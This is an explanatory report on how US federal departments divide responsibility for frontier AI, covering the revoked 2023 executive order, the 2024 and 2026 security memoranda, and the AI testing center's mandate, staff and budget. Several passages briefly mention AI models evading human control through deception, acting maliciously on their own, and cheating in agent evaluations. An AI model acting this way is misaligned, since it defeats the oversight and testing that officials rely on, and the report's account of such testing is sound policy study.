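# How US executive departments divide responsibility for frontier AI

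## What each department can and cannot do about frontier AI

In the United States, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury each hold part of the federal responsibility for frontier AI, as do the intelligence agencies and a few White House offices. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The risks at issue are catastrophic, meaning mass harm through cyberattacks, through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or through AI systems acting outside human control.

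If government testers found a new model to be dangerous on that scale a week before its release, no law as of early December 2026 would oblige any particular official to act, though several could try. The Commerce Department has come closest to stopping a model. In June 2026, though no law required it to act, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, and Anthropic withdrew both for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the order's legal basis plausible but uncertain, since Commerce had not made it public and most likely relied on export-control law.

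### Mandate, authority and capacity

An agency can have a mandate but lack legal authority, or have legal authority but lack the capacity to use it. A mandate is a task that Congress or the president has formally assigned to an agency. Legal authority is the power to make someone outside the agency do something or stop doing it. Capacity consists of money, computers, access to the models, and staff with the right skills and clearances.

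President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Treasury's mandate is clear, but participation is voluntary, so the order gives it no authority to demand anything from companies. Its capacity to run the clearinghouse is also doubtful. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

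In June, Commerce could restrict a model within hours, but that power did not include a way to find out whether the model was dangerous. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the evidence against Anthropic's model came from a trusted outside partner, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

### Where the legal force comes from

Authority over a private company starts with a statute, a law that Congress passes and the president normally signs. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches an expiry date in its text. Examples include the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct and question private industry for national defense.

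The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the laws that might apply to frontier AI, from export controls to copyright law. The Institute concluded that the executive branch could not build a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models without new legislation, but it thought several existing statutes were promising for parts of the job, especially the Defense Production Act.

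In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that the president could force a developer to hand over a model for vetting before release. They argue that compelled disclosure does not fit neatly into any part of the Defense Production Act. The alternatives, emergency-powers and communications statutes, would have to be stretched to cover it, and they think courts would probably reject those readings.

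The doubt about the Defense Production Act is debatable. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering section to make companies report safety-test results. The Institute found the public arguments against that use legally weak, though it conceded that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. No lawsuit had tested this use when the survey appeared. The Institute gave the act's expiry date as September 2025, but Ball and Frazier were still treating the act as a candidate in May 2026.

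An appropriation is also a statute, but it permits spending, usually for a single fiscal year. An agency cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not provided. Trump's June order contains a standard clause making its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency can have a mandate for years and do very little to carry it out.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes such orders as numbered, published in the Federal Register, and citing the authority on which the president relies. They bind agencies, but they can affect a company only by directing an agency to use a power that a statute already grants. The June order does not attempt even that. One clause leaves every agency's statutory authority unchanged, and another rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing of new models.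 A later president can also rescind an order. President Biden signed his main AI order on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

National security memoranda work much like executive orders, except that presidents address them to the security agencies and can keep parts of them secret. The current one on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), provides for a classified annex. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum, and a later president could replace it as easily as an executive order. Its fifteen addressees include the secretaries of Defense, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security, but not the secretary of Commerce, whose department runs the government's main public testing center for AI and administers export controls.

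Most of the present arrangements rest on voluntary agreements, which a company can leave without breaking any statute. In August 2026 the leading developers agreed at the White House to let the government review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public could not see the terms. The following month technology executives signed another accord, which Compton (2026) covered in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

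A developer might not dare to refuse the government's request. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), put "voluntary" in quotation marks because it saw the threat of immediate export controls behind the request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed to OpenAI, which limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the administration approved it in July. The think tank was certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference about motive, but it fits the order of events. If it is right, the government's practical power over a release is considerably larger than its legal power, and much less predictable, because nothing in writing sets its limits.

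### The departments side by side

Since September 2025 the administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a secondary designation. Since September 29, 2026, agencies have also had orders to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that this does not change the statutes or their definition of AI.

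| Department or office | Core mission | Strongest existing legal power over AI companies | Main frontier AI task today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Trade, industry and technical standards | Export controls, which BIS can impose on one company by letter | Voluntary model testing at NIST; export licensing at BIS |
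| Defense: its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Military defense; at the NSA, electronic intelligence and the security of classified networks | Contract terms, contract termination and the exclusion of risky suppliers | At the NSA, deciding which models cross a cyber threshold; elsewhere, bringing frontier models into military use |
| Energy: the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories | Nuclear weapons, energy and scientific research | Secrecy rules for nuclear-weapons information | Help with testing for nuclear risk; AI for science and security |
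| Homeland Security: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protection of civilian networks and critical infrastructure | Weak: its binding directives reach civilian federal agencies, not AI developers | Spreading AI-enabled cyber defenses to agencies, states and infrastructure operators |
| Treasury | Public finances, the financial system and sanctions | Foreign-investment review and sanctions | The vulnerability clearinghouse; a joint lead on the voluntary review of models |
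| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | Little beyond the terms of intelligence contracts | Intelligence on foreign AI; leadership of a new White House task force |
| White House offices for national security, science and cyber | Advice to the president and coordination of departments | None of their own; they advise on the president's powers | Consultation on which models need review; oversight of the agencies' plans |

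Congress wrote none of the powers in the third column with dangerous AI models in mind, so each applies to them awkwardly. Energy's power comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which covers a model only to the extent that it contains or reveals nuclear secrets. The Institute for Law & AI ranked that act among the less promising options. Treasury leads the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that reviews foreign stakes in American companies. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) covers that review, along with export controls and emergency economic powers, as part of the current legal framework. The committee can review a foreign investor's deal with an AI company, but it has no obvious way to hold back a model that an American company has built with American money.

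The Defense Department has leverage over AI developers as a customer, and at present that leverage is mostly useful for keeping models available rather than restricting them. In the June memorandum, Trump told the department to secure contracts under which no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. He also told it to end contracts, so far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policies. These powers would be of little use to an official who wanted to stop a model, and they give the department no leverage over a developer that does not want the government's business.

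The Energy Department's assignment also leans toward using AI. The Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, put the energy secretary in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one system (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). These laboratories have the nuclear expertise needed to seriously test a model's weapons knowledge, so the department is eager to use frontier AI and also helps examine it.

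The NSA appears in two rows of the table because it is both a Defense Department agency, whose director answers to the secretary of defense, and a member of the intelligence community, which the director of national intelligence coordinates. In his June 2026 executive order, Trump assigned the work to the defense secretary "through the Director of NSA". Several passages of that month's memorandum instead list the NSA director, the defense secretary and the intelligence director as separate parties to a joint task. More than one official could therefore be said to supervise the NSA's judgment of a particular model.

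Coordination shifted in October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The post gives Clayton direct access to the president and a reason to call meetings, but the appointment cannot by itself give him any power over a company that a statute did not already provide.

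### Five functions: see, test, warn, stop, respond

A department's name is a poor guide to what it could do in an emergency, so it helps to break the work into functions and ask who has the mandate, authority and capacity for each. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the federal government would handle AI-related security threats, used three functions: detecting, preventing and responding. Dividing the work into five separates jobs that in practice fall to different agencies.

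*Seeing* a model means knowing that it exists and roughly what it can do, preferably while the developer is still training it. Biden's order required companies to report this, but the current order lets them decide whether to approach the government.

NIST's testing center leads unclassified testing, which measures the danger from frontier AI. The center opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its website now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons there as examples of risks, and the classified benchmark in the June order covers only cyber capabilities. Neither text mentions an AI system escaping human control.

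To *warn* is to get a finding to the people who can use it, such as a hospital network, a bank or a rival developer with the same flaw. Treasury's clearinghouse and CISA both help with this. Secrecy is the usual obstacle, since an agency cannot simply send a classified result to a rural utility.

To *stop* a release is to prevent or reverse it. The difference between informal pressure and legal authority matters most here, because if a developer refuses a request, a department can compel it only with a power that courts will uphold.

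To *respond* is to limit the damage once harm has begun. Ball and Frazier describe an existing federal response fund that can pay for technical help to public and private bodies if CISA's director finds that a significant cyber incident is likely to occur imminently. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response", but the definition covers malfunctions, attacks and data loss in AI systems themselves, and the published text never uses the term again. An attack that a model carried out on a power grid would be a different kind of emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* says officials might then need to shut down a data center quickly, and warns that they may need to have such powers before the emergency starts.

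## The 2023 executive order and its revocation

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 30, 2023) assigned most of these functions to named departments and set a deadline for nearly every task. It gave Commerce the largest share of the work on safety and security.

### What each department received

The order's only binding requirement for AI developers was to report to the Commerce Department. Citing the Defense Production Act, Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring these reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and the security around them, and say who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

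The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

A developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so Biden used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce worked out its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly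 that size would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach the general model limit. (In practice it would take longer, because chips do not run at their theoretical maximum.)

Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, waited until September 2024 to propose turning this into a permanent regulation, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Steptoe explained in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* that companies would have to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions. Biden left office about four months after the proposal, and BIS seems to have neither finalized the rule nor formally withdrawn it.

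Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models. Biden relied on emergency economic powers for this instead of the Defense Production Act.

NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and for managing the risks of generative AI, and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for evaluating models and testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous testing. The tools had to cover at least nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, and Biden limited the work to guarding against them. The department had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and its existing funding allowed.

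The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend to the president how the government might regulate models that pose this risk. For infrastructure, the department also had to collect yearly risk assessments from the agencies that oversee sectors such as power and finance, write safety guidelines for operators, and set up an advisory board. The White House was then to coordinate steps toward making all or part of the guidelines compulsory.

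### The 2024 memorandum and its testers

Biden had also asked his staff to draft the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he signed on October 24, 2024. The memorandum divided the testing of frontier models by type of risk more clearly than the order had, and made all of the testing voluntary for companies.

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, became the developers' main point of contact with the government. It was to lead unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy", which includes a model acting maliciously by itself. Within 180 days, it had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Other agencies had to send CAISI their test results within 30 days. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm the public, CAISI would tell the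 developer and pass on recommendations, but Biden gave it no power to enforce them.

The NSA and the Energy Department were responsible for classified testing. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to build the ability to test models for offensive cyber threats. The Energy Department, working mainly through its nuclear-weapons agency, the NNSA, had 120 days to do the same for nuclear and radiological risk, and 180 days to finish its first evaluations. Each of these evaluations had to be finished within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model.

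Biological and chemical risk had no such lead agency on the classified side. Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI were to consult the Defense Department and write a roadmap for testing within 210 days, and Energy was to start a pilot project within 270. According to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024), the roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons. This was one reason for caution, since checking whether a model can help someone build a pathogen looks much like trying to build one. Still, a year after Biden's order, the government had set a deadline for a plan on one of the gravest risks on its list but had not yet written the plan.

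The larger problem was that all of these testing deadlines fell after Biden left office, so meeting them was left to his successor. Biden's term ended 88 days after he signed the memorandum. JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* lists the 120-day deadline as February 21, 2025, and the 180-day deadline as April 22.

### Two reviews and a memorandum left standing

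President Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his second term. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it, so Trump also told two of his policy councils to review that work.

Three days later Trump issued more specific instructions in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Senior White House officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those items, or propose to do so. A photo caption in Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) overstates this as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI,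 since work that did not conflict with the new policy could continue.

The 2024 national security memorandum was not among the 78 Biden actions that Trump revoked. Trump ordered his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days, by March 6, 2025, which ones to rescind. The second review, of actions taken under the revoked 2023 order, could also cover the memorandum, since Biden had issued it to fulfill a section of that order. Neither review seems to have led to a public decision on it.

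The memorandum formally ended in June 2026, when Trump signed a new one that, in the White House text, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz also treats it as replaced then. Biden's memorandum therefore remained formally in place for more than sixteen months of Trump's term, but the public record does not settle whether agencies regarded its deadlines as binding during that time.

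### What became of each task

The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, was the Trump administration's first broad reassignment of this work. It is a list of recommended actions and has less force than an executive order. On the day of its release, Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did with it.

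Much of the plan resembles Biden's order. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would work with frontier developers to evaluate national security risks, and that the plan encouraged CISA to update its incident response playbooks. The full text, available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, calls for NIST and CAISI to publish guidance for agencies that want to run their own evaluations. It also proposes a research program on AI control and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists biosecurity as an area for investment.

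In the table, "lapsed" means that no later published text assigns the task to anyone.

| Task | Who held it, and first deadline | After January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and clusters | Commerce; January 2024 | Ended. The permanent rule apparently never took effect, and reporting to the federal government is now voluntary |
| Reports on foreign customers training models in American clouds | Commerce; January 2024 | Instruction ended; the national emergency behind it remained in force |
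| Guidelines for testing and managing risk | NIST; July 2024 | Continued, with changes of content |
| Evaluation tools and testbeds | Energy; July 2024 | Testbeds revived by the Action Plan for a different purpose |
| Assessment of AI misuse for weapons | Homeland Security; April 2024 | A single report, due before the revocation; the Action Plan looks to CAISI to evaluate such risks |
| Yearly assessments of AI risk to infrastructure | Sector agencies, reporting to Homeland Security; January 2024 | Instruction ended; the Action Plan gives CISA a narrower job on incident playbooks |
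| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | White House science office, with NIST and Homeland Security; April 2024 | Instruction ended; biosecurity returned as a heading in the Action Plan |
| Contact with developers and unclassified testing | CAISI; April 2025 | Continued under a new name; endorsed by the Action Plan, absent from the 2026 memorandum |
| Classified cyber testing | NSA; February 2025 | Formally in force until June 2026, then replaced by a new NSA role under that month's executive order |
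| Classified nuclear and radiological testing | Energy, through the NNSA; February 2025 | Formally in force until June 2026, then lapsed as a written assignment |
| Roadmap for classified biological and chemical testing | Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI; May 2025 | Formally in force until June 2026, then lapsed |

The last two rows concern written assignments, and an agency can go on testing without one. A classified annex to the 2026 memorandum may also name a tester. The published part names none, but it instructs the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence to write standard test methods for AI in national security. That work is mainly meant to establish whether the government can rely on the systems it uses. It would not obviously lead anyone to check whether a commercial model can help a customer make a nerve agent.

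Energy still has a role in building testbeds, but their purpose has changed in a similar way. In 2023 Biden allowed the department to build evaluation tools and testbeds only to guard against threats. The Action Plan calls for Energy and the National Science Foundation to invest in testbeds where researchers can try out new AI systems and bring them to market.

### Why some tasks outlasted the order

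Revoking the executive order did not cancel the voluntary testing agreements, because those were between CAISI and two companies. FedScoop reported that CAISI had already agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before release when Biden signed the 2024 memorandum. In November 2024 CAISI also formed the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group for testing national security risks, which gave other departments a reason to keep working with CAISI.

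Money and staff probably mattered too, though this is an inference from how federal budgets work. Congress appropriates money to departments, and revoking an executive order does not take back that money or dismiss the scientists. The Energy Department already had both. The day after Biden signed the memorandum, the department announced in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that it and the NNSA were leading work on the risks of frontier AI. A roadmap that three agencies have not yet written has no staff of its own to defend it, but a laboratory with cleared staff and its own computers can continue for some time under its general mission.

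Some work under the order was also further along when Trump revoked it. NIST's guidelines had been due in July 2024, and published agency guidance stays available until someone withdraws it. Trump's officials chose to keep using NIST's main risk framework, which is older than Biden's order, but to edit it. The Action Plan calls for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change, although the Georgetown research center CSET pointed out in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

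Frontier-model evaluations also had political support. Bullock welcomed the Action Plan's section on them and described stronger government capacity as a bipartisan priority. Officials in both administrations wanted the government to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, but they disagreed about compelling companies to provide this information. The Action Plan objected to Biden's order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That complaint applies much more to the reporting rule than to voluntary testing.

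The reporting rule had almost none of these protections. It depended on compelling companies to report, the new administration disliked it, and BIS had not finished it. An agency can abandon a proposed rule by taking no further action, but repealing a final rule generally requires another public process. If BIS had finished the rule in the spring of 2024, Trump's officials could still have repealed it, but it would have taken longer and required more explanation. Commerce kept whatever authority the Defense Production Act gave it to demand the information, but it was no longer instructed to use that authority.

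### For and against mandates that a president can revoke

The people who wanted Biden's order revoked had a fair democratic argument. Congress had never voted for the reporting duty. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump won the election on that platform and revoked it. If a president could create lasting duties for private companies by signature alone, the next election would matter less than it should.

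Executive orders are also quick. Biden gave work to more than half a dozen departments in one day, and he allowed Commerce only 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. Trump later changed course just as quickly, without needing a vote in Congress. Klare describes the two directives of June 2026 as a turn toward a more cautious stance, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in that month's executive order resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

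Revocability also lets a government correct its mistakes, and the 10^26 threshold may have been one. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to using computing thresholds to decide which models the rule covered. A good technical reason to worry about such thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a fixed number will come to miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to catch. If the number had been in a statute, Congress would have found it hard to change.

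This last argument is weaker than it seems, because Congress could keep the threshold adjustable without letting a new president end the whole duty to report. Biden had already told Commerce to update the technical criteria regularly, and a law could include the same instruction.

The main argument against revocable mandates is that they may not last long enough for agencies to carry them out. An agency that wants to test models on classified networks has to hire people, wait for their clearances, build secure computing systems and persuade companies to hand over their most valuable property. Biden's 2024 memorandum allowed 120 days for the first stage of this work, but an unsympathetic administration took office after 88. Anyone considering a job in such a program would reasonably ask whether it would exist in a year. Likewise, a developer that expects a new president to drop a reporting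 rule has little reason to spend money preparing for it.

Interrupting a reporting requirement is also unusually harmful in frontier AI. After January 2025, no federal rule required developers to tell the government that they were training a very powerful model, and developers did not slow down to wait for a new rule. Restoring the requirement later would not recover the information officials missed in the meantime.

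Revocation can also leave officials unsure of their instructions. The 2024 memorandum remained formally in force for more than sixteen months after the order behind it was revoked. During that time, officials at Energy or Homeland Security could not have learned from public sources whether the biological roadmap was still due.

The case for making rules easy to revoke seems strongest for details such as thresholds and test methods, which ought to change often. It is weaker for the basic duties to report and to test, because these take years to establish and are of little use if they stop whenever a new president takes office. Several bills in Congress would put such duties into statute, but the agencies would still depend on yearly appropriations and on a president willing to see the work done.

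## Commerce's AI testing center: mandate, staff and money

CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, has continued since Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, but Congress has never passed a law establishing it. The commerce secretary sets most of its tasks and can change them by announcement. Most of its money comes from a yearly appropriation that would cover a few dozen staff.

### Three names and a changing list of tasks

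The trade publication MeriTalk summarized the mission of the original AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, as leading American work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models.

The Trump administration at first planned to keep "safety" in the AI Safety Institute's name. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission.

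The center stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary testing and remained the industry's main contact in government, but Lutnick also gave it jobs related to foreign competition. It now assesses foreign AI systems, looks for backdoors in them (hidden ways for an outsider to take control), and represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Because the staff is small, each of these jobs takes time away from testing American models.

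Under NIST's current task list, the center leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks". Both phrases limit what the center tests. Unclassified testing works for cyberattacks and much of biology and chemistry, but it can cover little of nuclear weapons design, and the list's examples do not include nuclear risk.

NIST does not define "demonstrable". The word seems to apply more readily to dangers that a tester can show in a current model than to dangers that researchers expect from later ones. The examples are introduced with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive, and the center could presumably study a model that resists human control if the resistance could be demonstrated. The center has already published a post on its research blog about cheating in evaluations of AI agents. But its published tasks no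 longer include testing for autonomy, which Biden explicitly assigned in his 2024 memorandum.

The autumn 2026 renaming, which followed Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" wording, changed little besides vocabulary. NIST edited its general page on AI a day after the order, and the page is now titled "Super Intelligence." The press was using the center's new name by October 12. The final task on the center's current list is almost the same as the final task in Lutnick's 2025 announcement, which Texas Border Business reprinted. Both call for the center to work for American "dominance" of international standards, for "AI" in 2025 and for "SI" now.

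NIST's industry consortium also changed its focus. It started in 2024 with about 200 partners to support safe and trustworthy AI. The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reported in June that the renamed consortium would focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

### How the company agreements work

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do so in 2024. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The announcement does not name those partners, but they presumably include OpenAI and Anthropic.

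Developers frequently give the center a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns that the safeguards worked against those prompts, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole the weights.

Testing a model properly takes a lot of work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on its "scaffolding", the software and tools around it, so testers have to try different set-ups to find the most the model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning, because the model may have reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed.

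By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that developers had not yet released. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI cannot block a release under this arrangement. If it finds a problem, the developer may fix it (NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements") or release the model anyway. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, notes that nobody in the federal government has to take the center's findings into account either. Transformer judged that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on Commerce's order against Anthropic in June, even though the center is part of Commerce.

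Transformer reports that in May Commerce took down a section of its website with details of the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

### What the budget buys

Transformer and IFP both put the center's fiscal year 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that. The other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies.

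Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, about $90 million (six times $15 million) and $80 million (eight times $10 million), and differ mainly in whether they count the loan. The $10 million figure is probably the better guide now, because fiscal 2026 ended on September 30 and the loan covered nothing after that date.

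Neither article gives a headcount for CAISI. In IFP's cost model, a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, which allows a rough estimate of the most staff CAISI could afford.

| Annual funding | What the figure is | Staff it would cover at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The center's regular appropriation | 29 |
| $15 million | Fiscal 2026 total, with the loan | 43 |
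| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | 77 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for doing every assigned task | 240 |

The last column includes no money for computers or contractors, so the real numbers should be lower. But junior and administrative staff cost less than $350,000 each, and other agencies can lend people at no charge.

The 2027 request is for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, more work on Chinese models, and tracking AI progress at home and abroad. The total is close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a "limited" center. Such a center could run core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but it would have little time to work with the intelligence agencies and could not get AI incident response into industry standards. The administration prepared the request before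 the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP considers markedly better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

Of IFP's $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million to bringing technical experts into government. The remaining $32 million or so would cover support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. Computing would get less than $6 million under IFP's formula, which looks low for a center that has to run the most expensive models repeatedly, unless developers provide free access.

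IFP is arguing for a bigger center and checked its staffing estimates against the British institute's, so the similarity between its total and the British budget is weak evidence that either figure is right. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page also reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers in January 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources. So officials in both branches accepted that the center was short of money months before the alarm over Mythos.

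Commerce could fund at least part of an increase in CAISI's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's managers can redirect roughly 70 percent of that, or $770 million. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the money they can redirect. The center's small budget is therefore partly the department's own choice, though the increase would take money from other NIST laboratories, whose work also matters.

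### Pay, hiring and outside help

IFP bases its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200, the 2025 maximum in Washington for GS-15, the highest grade on the government's general pay scale. IFP thinks the center's scientists and engineers need at least that grade, and that senior researchers and team leaders will need more. NIST can legally pay more through special posts for senior scientists and specialists, or through jobs outside the ordinary hiring rules. But with a $10 million appropriation, higher salaries would leave less money for other staff.

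Even so, observers widely credit the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, which names Paul Christiano. He was the center's head of AI safety as of July and used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. A few departures would hurt a team this small, and ABC News reported in November that some staff had left.

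Politics also affects recruitment. Most of the people who know frontier models best learned about them at the companies CAISI tests. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Officials can usually address the legitimate concern about judging a former employer's models by recusing themselves from particular cases. If a past job at an out-of-favor company rules out a candidate, the center, which already pays less than the industry, has even fewer people to choose from.

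CAISI makes up for some of its lack of staff by working with companies. In February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds AI tests for government and private customers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the agreement's first product came out in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

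Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. On average, they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Contrary to Scale's expectation, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. They usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use. CAISI could hardly have produced this useful information about chemical risk as cheaply alone. But the agreement's first benchmark came about twenty months after the agreement was announced, and developers release new models every few months.

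### Who runs the center

Chris Fall took over after Burns and resigned in July 2026. His resignation left the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, stepped in to lead it (Mullick 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). According to ABC News, Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

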